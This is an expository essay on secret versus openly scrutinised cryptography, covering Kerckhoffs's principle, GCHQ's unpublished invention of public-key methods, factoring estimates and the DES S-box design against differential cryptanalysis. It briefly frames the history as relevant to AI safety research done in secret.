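# Secret and Openly Scrutinized Development of Cryptography

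## Keys, designs and Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptography is the study and practice of protecting information from people who are not meant to read or alter it. For most of its history, it belonged to governments and armies, which kept their methods secret. Since the 1970s, academics and engineers have also formed a public research community, in which they publish their systems and attack each other's. Some companies have adopted published methods, while others have guarded their own as trade secrets. Decades of similar work in secret and in public have left a record of who found errors in cryptography, how late they found them, and what the owners then repaired. This record is also relevant to the newer question of how well errors in AI safety research can be corrected if a few organisations do the research in secret. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) have already asked, in *The Pitfalls of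 "Security by Obscurity"*, what people who work on AI can learn from the security community's experience with transparency.

### Ciphers, keys and the cost of a search

A cipher is a procedure that uses a key to turn a readable message into an unreadable one and back. The key is a short secret value that the users can change at will. Everything else about the system (the algorithm, its constants, the protocol that two devices follow when they connect) is the design. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon pictured a machine that takes in letters and puts out different ones. The key is the setting of the machine's controls.

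In a brute-force search, an attacker who knows the design and has intercepted a message tries every key until one yields sensible text. A key of n binary digits, or bits, has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work.

In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008), Nohl, Evans and colleagues described an array of 64 chips that they programmed to attack the cipher of a common contactless smart card. The array could try all 2^48 keys in under 50 minutes, or about 94 billion keys a second. The other rows below are calculated from this speed, which is a realistic one for an attacker.

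| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10^14 | 50 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

On average, a search finds the right key halfway through. The smart card's cipher was very simple, and the same chips would test keys more slowly for a more complex one. Neither correction matters for the last row, where a machine a million times faster would still need about 10^14 years, thousands of times the age of the universe.

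Cryptographers use the same scale for attacks that are more efficient than brute force. A system has n bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2^n steps. This number can't exceed the length of the key in bits, and much of cryptanalysis, the study of how to break cryptographic systems, is a search for attacks that take fewer steps than trying every key.

The gap can be very large. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with the same substitute throughout a message. It has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26, or roughly as many as an 88-bit key. The array of 64 chips would need more than a hundred million years to try them all. Yet Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, solved such a cipher on paper in a few steps. The most common symbol in his French example had to stand for E. A three-letter word that began and ended with E had to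 be *été*, and a one-letter word before it had to be *a*. He worked out the remaining letters from these.

Shannon later worked out how much text an attacker needs before only one solution fits. He divided the size of the key (the logarithm of the number of possible keys) by the redundancy of the language, meaning how predictable its patterns make each letter. For simple substitution in English he got about 30 letters. He had rounded the logarithm loosely, and the exact value gives 38 letters, which is still less than a line of print.

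A figure in bits of security describes the best attack found so far. For a given design, it can only fall as people study it. If nobody has seriously tried to break the design, the figure means very little.

### The six rules of 1883

Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris and, as Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, notes, a keen supporter of the constructed language Volapük. He published his article in a French military journal at a time when the army enciphered its messages with a secret code dictionary. A sound military system, he argued, had to meet six conditions:

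1. It must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without inconvenience.
3. The correspondents must be able to share and remember the key without written notes, and to change it when they please.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, with no mental strain and no long list of rules.

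Kerckhoffs wrote that everyone accepted the last three requirements and that the dispute was over the first three. Some authorities held that an order in the field needs protection for only three or four hours, so a cipher that resists for that long is good enough. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Besides, once the enemy has solved one message, he can immediately read every later one in the same key.

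The second rule is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle: a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows its whole design and lacks only the key. Kerckhoffs specified that by "secret" he meant the material part of the system, such as its tables, dictionaries and machines, and not the key. An army has to give these to many people, and even without treason, anyone who carries a copy into battle may lose it. Commanders also cannot change their conventions whenever they like. Kerckhoffs observed that the need for secrecy in effect restricted enciphered correspondence to commanders-in-chief, which defeated much of its purpose. He gave the example of a Spaniard who, during Napoleon's war in Spain, stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Lerida and Mequinenza.

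Losing a key is less serious, since the correspondents can agree on another. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that readers who know the second rule often forget this clause of the third, although the two work together. Kerckhoffs was warier of relying on key changes than later summaries suggest. He called the freedom to change keys essential, but also a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on in the confusion of a long campaign.

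Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives another argument for putting the secrecy in the key. If a machine picks the key at random, anyone can calculate how much work it takes to guess it, as in the table above, but nobody can calculate this for a hidden algorithm. "Security by obscurity" is the usual, pejorative name for relying on the secrecy of the design.

Shannon stated the principle more bluntly. To make his mathematics tractable, he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", which later writers call Shannon's maxim. He expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system, and gave two answers. He argued first that this ignorance can count as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell which of three equally likely types of cipher he faces, he has three times as many possibilities to try, which adds about 1.6 bits by the measure above. Second, he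 argued that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because a user must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

### Not relying on secrecy, and publishing

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2002) explained in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* that Kerckhoffs's principle requires only that security not depend on the design's secrecy. It does not require designers to publish their designs, though people often read it that way. A secret design can fully satisfy the second rule, provided that the system would remain secure if the design were stolen.

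The case for publication also depends on the claim that outsiders will find errors that insiders miss. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, in a 1975 passage that the blog post *Friday Star Wars* reproduces, argued that when protection depends only on keys, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without fear that the review will weaken it. The principle therefore makes open scrutiny (examination by anyone, with freedom to publish the results) safe, but whether such scrutiny finds many errors is an empirical question.

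Kerckhoffs also wanted openness, though largely for a different reason. He urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, that students could pass on to anyone, and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. He worried that officers who had never learned to break ciphers would keep making the mistakes that reveal the keys of even the best ones. He told a story to show how little the insiders knew of their own weakness. During the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch from a French military attaché arrived in Paris on a Sunday, when the official who handled such messages was away. The minister, who did not know the key, asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer read the dispatch within a few hours. Kerckhoffs blamed such misplaced confidence partly on the complete absence of serious work on deciphering.

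By 2002 a large public community of cryptanalysts existed, and some of its members argued forcefully that open scrutiny finds flaws that secret development misses. Bellovin and Bush (2002) wrote in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous* that open analysis had repeatedly exposed weaknesses the original designers had not thought of. Schneier went further, saying he could not think of one secretly developed cryptographic system that had become public without the community finding flaws in it. This is testimony from people who knew the field well, but it does not compare secret development with open development. Schneier also held that almost all cryptographic systems are insecure, which must include many published ones. A comparison would require knowing whether insiders had already found each flaw, how long it survived, and whether anybody fixed it.

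There is a respectable case for keeping designs secret. A closed organisation can employ skilled cryptanalysts to attack its designs before anyone relies on them, without giving the enemy anything to study. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* opposes security by obscurity, but it describes such an arrangement. A military organisation will generally refuse any system until its own signals-intelligence staff have approved it, and they need the full details, but the public does not. Publication would also teach the enemy how to build good ciphers, which according to Schneier is why the US National Security Agency (NSA) historically withheld its designs.

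Jerry Leichter (2014), in *NSA versus DES etc*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, defended secret designs as defence in depth. An enemy needs both the algorithm and the key, so he saw no reason to give either away. Leichter compared a secret design to a plan of attack, which a general hides for as long as he can while preparing for the day when the enemy works it out. He granted that designs leak more readily than keys. Hall and colleagues, who favour transparency, concede that hiding a system may slow attackers down if its designers have built it as well as anyone can. But they call relying on secrecy risky at best and, at worst, a source of false confidence.

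Both camps can therefore accept Kerckhoffs's principle, but they disagree about whether a closed group checks its own work well enough and how much the head start is worth. Leichter's argument, as he said himself, holds only if the layers fail independently. The smart card that Nohl and colleagues attacked did not meet this condition, because the secrecy of its cipher had hidden the cipher's weakness. The card used 48-bit keys, which experts had long regarded as too short, and its practical security had rested mainly on the belief that the cipher was secret. When Nohl and colleagues recovered the design, they found flaws that made it even less secure than its key length suggested.

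According to Schneier, publishing a design is beneficial only if a large group of people is able and willing to evaluate it and others on the same side can learn from the mistakes. He thought missile guidance failed the second condition because publication would help potential enemies but few friendly builders. Confidential review is an option between full secrecy and full publication, in which an organisation shows a secret design to selected outside experts who may not publish its details.

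### Designs, attacks and discoveries

Kerckhoffs wrote his second rule about designs, but an organisation can also keep an attack secret, or a discovery, and the consequences differ.

Someone who knows how to break a system that other people still use may keep the method secret. The system's owner may want time for a repair, or an intelligence agency may want to go on reading the traffic. The users carry a risk they cannot see, and silence protects them only as long as nobody hostile finds the same method. Bellovin and Bush cited an attack through the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of addresses, to show that hostile parties can learn of a problem long before most defenders do. They thought the delay had probably held back cryptographic protection for the directory. Silence can also remove the pressure to repair flaws. According to *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, an essay on Schneier's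 website, software companies used to deny that flaws existed and leave them unfixed, until publishing such flaws became routine. Kerckhoffs had faced the same choice over his own army's weak ciphers, and he published. He did not think this made him a bad citizen, because France's enemies could have exploited the weakness all too easily.

A discovery is new knowledge about what is possible, such as a theorem or a kind of system that nobody had thought of. Keeping a discovery secret harms people who could have used or improved it, and those who spend years finding it again, but it doesn't expose users to attack. Shannon's theory began as classified work. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015) traces both of Shannon's famous papers, of 1948 and 1949, to a 1945 technical report classified "Confidential".

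Modern cryptography has well-documented cases of secret ciphers, secret attacks and secret discoveries. Manufacturers and standards bodies kept the ciphers of mobile phones, car keys and police radios secret for years. Intelligence agencies have known of attacks that academics found only later. GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, one of the most important advances in the field, and did not publish it.

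## British intelligence's unpublished discovery of public-key cryptography

Kerckhoffs wanted correspondents to be able to change their key whenever they pleased. To do so at a distance, they need a safe way to get the new key to each other, which is a great deal of work for a large army. James Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that by the 1960s managing key material had become a burden for the armed forces. Ellis worked for the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), the part of GCHQ that supplied the British government and forces with ciphers. He and his colleagues assumed that two people could not communicate securely without already sharing a secret, so they saw no point in looking for a way to communicate without one.

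In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encipher a message, and keeps secret another key that deciphers it. GCHQ staff worked out the idea, which they called non-secret encryption, and several methods for it in the 1970s. They published nothing until 1997, about twenty years after academics had found and published the same methods.

### Ellis's three tables

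Ellis changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone Laboratories report. It described a telephone on which the recipient drowns out the speaker by adding noise to the line. The recipient can subtract the noise because he knows what he added, but an eavesdropper hears only noise, even if he has identical equipment and knows how the system works. Ellis realised that this system needed no shared secret because the recipient took part in the encipherment. One night in bed he wondered whether the same approach could work for ordinary enciphered text, and by his own account he had a proof within minutes.

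In his January 1970 report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, Ellis treated a cipher machine as a look-up table, since one can in principle list its output for every possible input. He imagined three tables, M1, M2 and M3, and assumed the interceptor had a copy of each.

1. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in M1 and sends the result, x, to the sender.
2. The sender looks up x and the message p together in M2 and sends back the result, z.
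3. The recipient looks up z and k together in M3 and finds p.

M1 lists its numbers in random order, so nobody can get from x back to k without searching the list. M2 has a separate column for every x, and each column scrambles all the possible messages differently. M3 holds the instructions for unscrambling these columns, arranged by k instead of x, so the recipient, who knows k, can go straight to the right place. The interceptor knows only x and z, and has to search either M1 for k or a column of M2 for the message p. For a 100-bit message, or about 20 letters, the column has 2^100 entries.

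Ellis acknowledged that nobody could build tables of that size either. He had proved only that such a system was theoretically possible, and he warned that the gap between this and a working system could be immense. A working system needed a mathematical operation that behaved like the tables. Ellis knew plenty of operations that nobody could reverse, but he needed one that the recipient could reverse and the interceptor could not. He suggested looking for a process that people could undo only if they knew something hidden about the numbers in it. His own attempts had failed, though some had seemed "tantalisingly near to success", and he hoped that the report would prompt more proficient people to try.

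### Cocks's two primes

Nearly four years passed before anyone at GCHQ succeeded. Clifford Cocks recalled in *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, an interview in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, that some of those who had tried thought the idea was crazy. He had recently left a doctorate in number theory and had been at GCHQ for a few weeks when his mentor, Nick Patterson, gave him the problem as a mathematical puzzle. He had not realised how many people had already failed at it. He needed an operation that was easy to do and hard to undo, thought of multiplying primes, and had the basis of a method overnight.

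*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) sets out the method in four short paragraphs. The method uses remainders. The expression "a mod n" means the remainder after dividing a by n, so 17 mod 5 is 2. The example below uses very small primes.

1. The recipient chooses two primes, P and Q, such that P does not divide Q − 1 and Q does not divide P − 1. He sends their product, N, to the sender. With P = 5 and Q = 7, N is 35.
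2. The sender turns the message M into C = M^N mod N. If M is 3, C is 3^35 mod 35, which is 12.
3. The recipient finds a number P′ for which P × P′ mod (Q − 1) is 1, and a number Q′ for which Q × Q′ mod (P − 1) is 1. Here P′ is 5, because 25 mod 6 is 1, and Q′ is 3, because 21 mod 4 is 1.
4. He calculates C^P′ mod Q and C^Q′ mod P. Here 12^5 mod 7 is 3, and 12^3 mod 5 is also 3. The only number below 35 that leaves both remainders is 3, which is the message.

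The method works because, by Fermat's little theorem, raising a number to the power of a prime Q does not change its remainder mod Q. Since N is P × Q, the sender's step has the same effect mod Q as raising M to the power P, and P′ undoes this. The same holds with P and Q swapped. An interceptor sees N and C, but needs P and Q to calculate P′ and Q′. A small N such as 35 is easy to factor, so the security of Cocks's method rested on the difficulty of factoring a very large N.

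In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described nearly the same method, now called RSA after their initials. In RSA, the recipient also chooses a number e, calculates a number d for which e × d mod (P − 1)(Q − 1) is 1, and publishes N and e. The sender calculates M^e mod N, and the recipient recovers M by raising the result to the power d, mod N. With the primes 5 and 7, e could be 5, which makes d 5, and the message 3 is encrypted as 33. Cocks's method is the special case in which e equals N.

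Ellis thought the differences between Cocks's scheme and RSA were superficial. RSA allows a small exponent e, which makes enciphering simpler. Cocks's method of deciphering separately mod P and mod Q saves work and later became well known among RSA users.

### Williamson's exchange of keys

Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks and a friend since childhood, described a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson 1974). It relies on the fact that raising a number to the powers k and l gives the same result in either order. The sender raises the message to a secret power k and transmits the result. The recipient raises this to a secret power l and returns it. The sender then undoes k and sends back the message with only l applied, and the recipient undoes l. Each message takes three transmissions, whereas Cocks's method needs two.

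An interceptor could read the message if he could solve the discrete logarithm problem, which Williamson called the distance problem. The problem is to find x, given B and B^x in such a system of numbers. Williamson could not show that breaking his scheme required solving this problem, so there might be an easier way to break it.

Williamson (1976) described a simpler method in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*. Everyone, including the interceptor, knows a base x. One party picks a secret number a and sends x^a, and the other picks b and sends x^b. Each raises the number he receives to the power of his own secret number, so both arrive at x^ab, which they can use as an ordinary key. For example, with base 2 and remainders mod 11, parties with secret numbers 3 and 6 send 8 and 9, and each calculates a shared key of 3. Ellis wrote that Williamson had thought of this long before writing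 it down.

### The public rediscovery

Two American academics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, presented the general idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, but had no practical method. Ellis wrote in a classified paper the following month that the two had little idea how to find one, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre. They found one a month later. Their paper *New Directions in Cryptography*, published that November, contains Williamson's key exchange, except that they required the modulus to be prime. Williamson had dated his own paper 10 August.

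*New Directions* also introduced the digital signature, which lets anyone check who sent a message. The owner of a key pair applies his secret key to a message, and everyone else can use the public key to confirm that only he could have done so. The mathematics of Cocks's method would have allowed this, but Schneier (1998) writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ did not think of it. Ellis's history supports this. When Ellis praised RSA in 1987 for using the same process to encipher and decipher, the benefit he named was simpler equipment rather than signatures.

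GCHQ also missed a family of public-key schemes that Hellman published with Ralph Merkle, whom Schneier counts among the inventors of public-key cryptography. These schemes rely on the knapsack problem, the problem of finding which items from a list add up to a given total. Ellis admitted that nobody in the closed community had anticipated them, but added that their security was weak. He also observed drily that academics had proposed many schemes and had "sometimes" analysed them. The public researchers had therefore had more ideas than GCHQ, though some were weak.

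### Too expensive to use

Cocks told Chalkdust that GCHQ thought very seriously about how to use its discovery but concluded, rightly in his view, that the cost was too high. The method would have needed special-purpose hardware and would still have been very slow, and the aim had been to save money on distributing keys. In a 1976 paper, Williamson guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key. He also thought that special hardware could quite easily reach the speed of a telegraph, which suggests that the obstacle was price rather than feasibility.

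In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of classified lectures for newcomers, Boak (1981) gave further reasons why the NSA was not yet ready to accept public-key cryptography "as a wave of the future". Users would have to guard their primes as carefully as ordinary keys and change them fairly often. Even the shortest message would require the whole key of about 1,000 bits, and a single transmission error would make the whole message unreadable. An impostor could also send messages under somebody else's name. Digital signatures partly solve this last problem, as long as people can be sure whose public key they are using. Boak did not mention them, although they were in the title of the RSA paper four years earlier. He did see promise in using the method to send out conventional keys, which became one of its main uses.

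Schneier argued that GCHQ never understood the significance of its discovery. He thought it did not see the idea as a solution to key management, because an army can pass keys down its chain of command. The internal documents contradict him on this point. In his 1970 report, Ellis called remote key-setting a very profitable use of the idea, and Boak said that both agencies were trying to solve key distribution. Schneier is more convincing when he points out that soldiers rarely need to communicate securely with strangers. Businesses and private citizens do, but they were not GCHQ's customers.

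The journalist Duncan Campbell (1999) put more of the blame on secrecy. In *Going to war over prime numbers*, he described a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms-control treaties, who first learned of public-key cryptography from *Scientific American* and started work immediately. By 1986, RSA was running in monitoring equipment around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Campbell concluded that GCHQ had let its discovery stagnate and left the world less secure.

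This criticism is only partly fair. Publication in 1973 would not have made computers any faster. According to Schneier, the first military device to use public-key cryptography, the STU-III secure telephone, did not arrive until the 1980s, years after the method became public. Boak's lectures (declassified in 2015) also record that both agencies had studied the idea ever since the British proposed it, contrary to Campbell's belief that they had lost it. But secrecy did keep the idea from people who wanted it for other purposes, such as the treaty designer. It delayed them by about six years counting from Ellis's proof, or about three and a half counting from Cocks's method to RSA.

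### The release in 1997 and the NSA's claims

Schneier dates the release of Ellis's history to 1 December 1997, less than a week after Ellis died. Cocks told Chalkdust that he was about to give a talk on a new public-key idea and expected the audience to ask whether he had worked on the early ones. Rumours had circulated for years. In 1982, Diffie had travelled to Cheltenham, taken Ellis to a pub and asked how he came to invent non-secret encryption. Ellis answered that Diffie was the one who had invented it.

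Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that the release was thoroughly unsatisfactory as historical evidence. CESG had posted electronic texts but would not provide the originals, so historians could not rule out that the texts had been improved later. Other evidence has since weakened this objection. Bomgardner cites an internal NSA memorandum of October 1976 that refers to Williamson's 1974 paper, which cites Cocks's note. Boak also confirms in his lectures that a British colleague had the idea first.

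Boak's account also casts doubt on a claim by Admiral Bobby Inman, the director of the NSA, that his agency discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s and classified them. Campbell noted that nobody had substantiated this claim. Boak, speaking to colleagues who had clearance, said the British had the idea five years before its public invention, and claimed only that the NSA had studied it since. Boak was lecturing to newcomers and might not have known of more closely held work, so Inman may still have been right, but the available evidence suggests that the NSA learned of the idea from GCHQ.

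### Closed communities and the factoring estimate

Ellis did not regret the secrecy. He wrote that most scientists' work becomes valuable when others read it, but cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible. Cryptographers therefore work, he said, in closed communities with "sufficient professional interaction to ensure quality". The NSA mathematician Robert Kibler shared his concern about adversaries, and worried in 1979 that public-key methods might improve commercial devices and so hamper the agency's codebreakers. He was more certain that the wider world would learn more about cryptography and that this would erode the agency's technical advantage. GCHQ's record partly supports Ellis. A small group there discovered public-key cryptography before anyone else, and Cocks found his colleagues more willing than academics to share half-finished ideas.

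In his 1976 paper, Williamson explained that he had delayed writing it partly because he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption". He could not prove that an interceptor would need any particular amount of work to break it, and this worried him even though he recognised that the same was true of ordinary ciphers. He had not calculated how large his numbers needed to be for security, and he had to assume that somebody who knew more number theory could find suitable ones. He regretted that he lacked the background to follow the public research on computational complexity. He had also found a way to produce more bits of key than the parties transmitted. He suspected a flaw but could not find one, and asked for help. Campbell remarked that an academic in his position could have consulted the best specialists anywhere in the world.

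Boak similarly worried that a fast method of factoring might exist even though mathematicians had not found one. He saw no evidence that many people had worked on the problem, which had no known commercial use, and the NSA had not made an all-out effort either. The publication of RSA gave people a reason to work on it.

In his note, Cocks estimated that an interceptor would need about N^(1/4) steps to factor N, ignoring a much smaller multiplier. For a 512-bit N, this is 2^128 steps, or 128 bits of security, far beyond any search. Cavallar, Dodson and colleagues finished factoring such a number on 22 August 1999, using about 300 computers at twelve sites in six countries (*Factorization of a 512-Bit RSA Modulus*, 2000). They reported the total effort as 8,400 years of work for a machine that performs a million instructions per second, which is about 2^58 instructions. Cocks's estimate was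 therefore too high by a factor of at least 2^70, or about 10^21.

The gap came from better mathematics. Faster computers made 2^58 instructions practical, but they didn't reduce the number of steps required. The reduction came in particular from methods that look for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. For N = 35, the numbers 6 and 1 work, because their squares, 36 and 1, both leave remainder 1. Their difference, 5, shares a factor with 35, and this factor is one of the primes. When N is large, nobody finds such a pair directly, so the methods collect millions of relations between numbers that factor into small primes, then combine some of these relations so that each side is a square.

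John Brillhart and Michael Morrison had used an early version, the continued fraction method, to factor a 39-digit number in 1970, three years before Cocks wrote his note. Public researchers moved on to the quadratic sieve in the 1980s and the number field sieve in the 1990s. Two records listed by Cavallar and colleagues show how much the method matters. In 1994, a team used the quadratic sieve to factor a 129-digit number, which took 5,000 of the machine-years described above. Two years later, factoring a 130-digit number with the number field sieve took 1,000.

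In Cocks's estimate, the work needed to factor N squares each time the length of N doubles. The number field sieve's running time grows much more slowly. The figures below come from his estimate and from Cavallar and colleagues' formula for the sieve, without its small correction term.

| Length of N | Cocks's estimate | Number field sieve |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2^128 | 2^64 |
| 1,024 bits | 2^256 | 2^87 |
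| 2,048 bits | 2^512 | 2^117 |

If GCHQ had put Cocks's method into service in 1973 and wanted an attack to require 2^100 steps, as in Ellis's example, Cocks's estimate would have called for an N of 400 bits, or about 120 digits. Public researchers factored a number of that length in 1993, and an enemy could then have read any messages it had stored.

GCHQ might well have corrected the estimate itself before relying on the method. A closed group can find its own mistakes, as GCHQ's cryptographers later did with Soliloquy, another public-key scheme. By 1981, Boak was already talking of keys of about 1,000 bits, far longer than Cocks's formula required, although by then the agencies could read the public research as well as their own. *The Number Field Sieve*, a set of lecture slides from 2022, lists records for factoring numbers of this kind, and the largest has 250 digits, or about 830 bits,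 which is still below Boak's figure.

Commercial users were slower to act on the researchers' findings. A 1991 report had recommended 1,024-bit keys for most purposes, but 512-bit keys still protected about 95% of online commerce outside the United States in 1999. Cavallar and colleagues blamed American export restrictions, which the government relaxed in January 2000.

Public researchers eventually found a weakness in one of Williamson's choices as well. He had first thought of using the number system GF(2^q), and colleagues pointed out that others would work, including remainders modulo a prime. According to *The Number Field Sieve*, researchers in 2014 found a method for computing discrete logarithms in GF(2^q) whose running time grows only slightly faster than a fixed power of the key length. The method does not work for the prime moduli that Diffie and Hellman had chosen.

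## Attacks that agencies found first and kept secret

Agencies have kept attacks secret, as well as discoveries such as public-key cryptography, while other people went on designing systems that these attacks could break. Researchers working in secret on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an American cipher of the 1970s, and on Soliloquy, a scheme that GCHQ designed in 2007, understood an attack before the public did and used it to judge their own designs.

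### A published cipher with unpublished reasons

In May 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now called NIST, invited developers to submit a cipher for protecting unclassified government data. Few replied, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), so NBS asked again in August 1974. It chose a cipher from IBM, which had already sold encryption for cash transactions, and asked the NSA to help evaluate the cipher.

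NBS adopted DES in 1977 and published the whole algorithm, but IBM did not publish the reasons for its design choices. NIST's short history, *Data Encryption Standard*, mentions two public workshops on the proposal. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that participants at one of them concluded that the algorithm was sound but complained that they could not fully assess it without the design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information, which the agency had asked IBM not to discuss.

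DES enciphers 64 bits at a time under a 56-bit key. It splits each block into two halves and mixes them in 16 rounds. A round has four steps:

1. Expand one half from 32 bits to 48 by repeating some of them.
2. Combine the result with 48 bits of the key by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree.
3. Split the result into eight groups of six bits and look up each group in its own table, called an S-box, which returns four bits.
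4. Rearrange the 32 bits that come out and XOR them with the other half of the block. The two halves then change places.

The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES. If they were linear too, an attacker could find the key by solving simple equations. The security of DES therefore depends heavily on their contents, and many people suspected that IBM was silent about them to hide a trapdoor.

### Differential cryptanalysis

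Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, and Eli Biham began studying an attack on ciphers of this type in 1988. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), they called it differential cryptanalysis because it follows the difference between two messages through the cipher's rounds. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in bits he chooses.

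The key does not affect the differences. If the same six key bits k are XORed with a in one message and b in the other, the two inputs to the S-box are a ⊕ k and b ⊕ k, where ⊕ stands for XOR. Their difference is a ⊕ b because the two copies of k cancel. The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters an S-box without knowing either input.

He can't be sure which difference comes out, but some are much likelier than others. Take the first S-box, S1, and the input difference 110100. There are 64 ordered pairs of inputs with this difference. If they spread evenly over the 16 possible output differences, each would occur four times. The actual counts are very uneven:

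| Output difference | Pairs out of 64 |
|---|---|
| 0001 | 8 |
| 0010 | 16 |
| 0011 | 6 |
| 0100 | 2 |
| 0111 | 12 |
| 1000 | 6 |
| 1101 | 8 |
| 1111 | 6 |
| The other eight | 0 |

Suppose the message bits on their way to S1 are 000001 and 110101, and the output difference is 1101. Only eight inputs to S1 are consistent with this. Since the attacker knows the message bits, each input gives him one candidate for the six key bits, so he has eight candidates instead of 64. A second pair, 100001 and 010101, with the output difference 0011, gives six candidates. Only 010111 and 100011 are on both lists, and a pair with a different input difference can show which of them is correct.

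In the full cipher, the attacker sees only the output of the last round. He has to guess how the differences develop from round to round, and his guess is right for only a small fraction of the pairs. With enough pairs, the correct key bits still turn up more often than any others. The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found covers two rounds and can then repeat. It holds with a probability of about 1 in 234, and each repetition divides that probability by 234 again.

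Biham and Shamir could break a version of DES with eight rounds in two minutes on a personal computer. Breaking all 16 rounds required 2^47 messages chosen by the attacker, or about a million gigabytes of text. This was the first published attack on the full cipher to beat brute force, which takes 2^55 steps because of a symmetry in DES. It was still very impractical for reading anyone's messages, because the attacker needs the target's machine to encipher all that text, whereas he can run a brute-force search on his own computers.

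Biham and Shamir also tested altered versions of DES, and nearly every change made the cipher weaker. With the S-boxes in a different order, 2^38 chosen messages could be enough to break the cipher. If the designers had filled the S-boxes at random, an attacker could have broken 97% of the resulting ciphers with about 2^20 message pairs.

### What IBM knew in 1974

The reason for this resistance became public shortly before the book went to press. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM design team, told Biham and Shamir that his colleagues had known of the attack in 1974 and had designed DES to resist it. Coppersmith then published the criteria in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). IBM had called the method the "T attack".

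One criterion limits the unevenness in the table above. For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 pairs may produce the same output difference. Biham and Shamir counted every pair twice, once in each order, so the largest entry for S1, 16 out of 64, is exactly at this limit. Other criteria force the differences to spread to more S-boxes from round to round, and each additional S-box reduces the attacker's chance of a correct guess to a quarter or less of what it was.

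The designers had also worked out the best pattern for an attacker, in which three neighbouring S-boxes receive a difference in every second round and none do in the rounds between. They added a criterion to make this pattern less likely and reduced its probability to 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir later found and used the same pattern.

Coppersmith was defending his own work, and he spoke only after others had rediscovered the attack. But the S-boxes support his account. Anyone can check that they meet the criteria, and the experiments with random S-boxes show that this is very unlikely to happen by chance. Coppersmith notes that by 1976 an outside group around Martin Hellman had inferred several of the criteria from the published S-boxes, though they didn't know the attack that explained them.

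According to Coppersmith, IBM kept silent after discussions with the NSA because publishing the criteria would have revealed the attack. The attack worked against many ciphers, and revealing it would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries. The method stayed secret for about 16 years, until Sean Murphy published it in 1990 in an attack on a Japanese cipher. Papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed.

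Public designers worked without this knowledge for all that time. The Japanese company NTT described its cipher FEAL-8 as better than DES in several respects, but Biham and Shamir broke it with about 128 chosen messages. They also broke one version of Snefru, a function Ralph Merkle had designed at Xerox, in three minutes on a personal computer. Merkle had offered $1,000 for breaking Snefru. These designers had published their work and invited attacks, but for some years nobody outside IBM and the agencies knew the most important attack.

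Once differential cryptanalysis was public, people made new mistakes with it and corrected them quickly. Several researchers proposed protecting DES with S-boxes that had perfectly even difference tables. Biham and Shamir showed in their book that this would make DES far weaker, since about 2^30 pairs would then be enough to break it. An even table guarantees that some small changes to a single S-box's input can leave its output unchanged, which IBM's criteria had ruled out.

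### Stronger S-boxes and a shorter key

Critics of DES had accused the NSA of planting a trapdoor in the algorithm and making IBM shorten the key. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated both accusations, using interviews and more than 200 pages of documents. Its staff concluded in the unclassified summary that the NSA had not tampered with the design and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. They also found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient.

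Dickie George, who had served on one of the NSA's evaluation teams, described a more direct role for the agency at a conference in 2011. According to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), he said "We had to change the S-boxes" so that they would withstand practical attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the Senate staff's finding that IBM had made all the decisions about the algorithm. George had spent a year going through the old papers and admitted that the various teams' notes did not always agree, so it remains unclear who deserves credit for which S-box entries. But George, Coppersmith and the Senate staff all denied that there was a trapdoor, and researchers have not found one in decades of public study.

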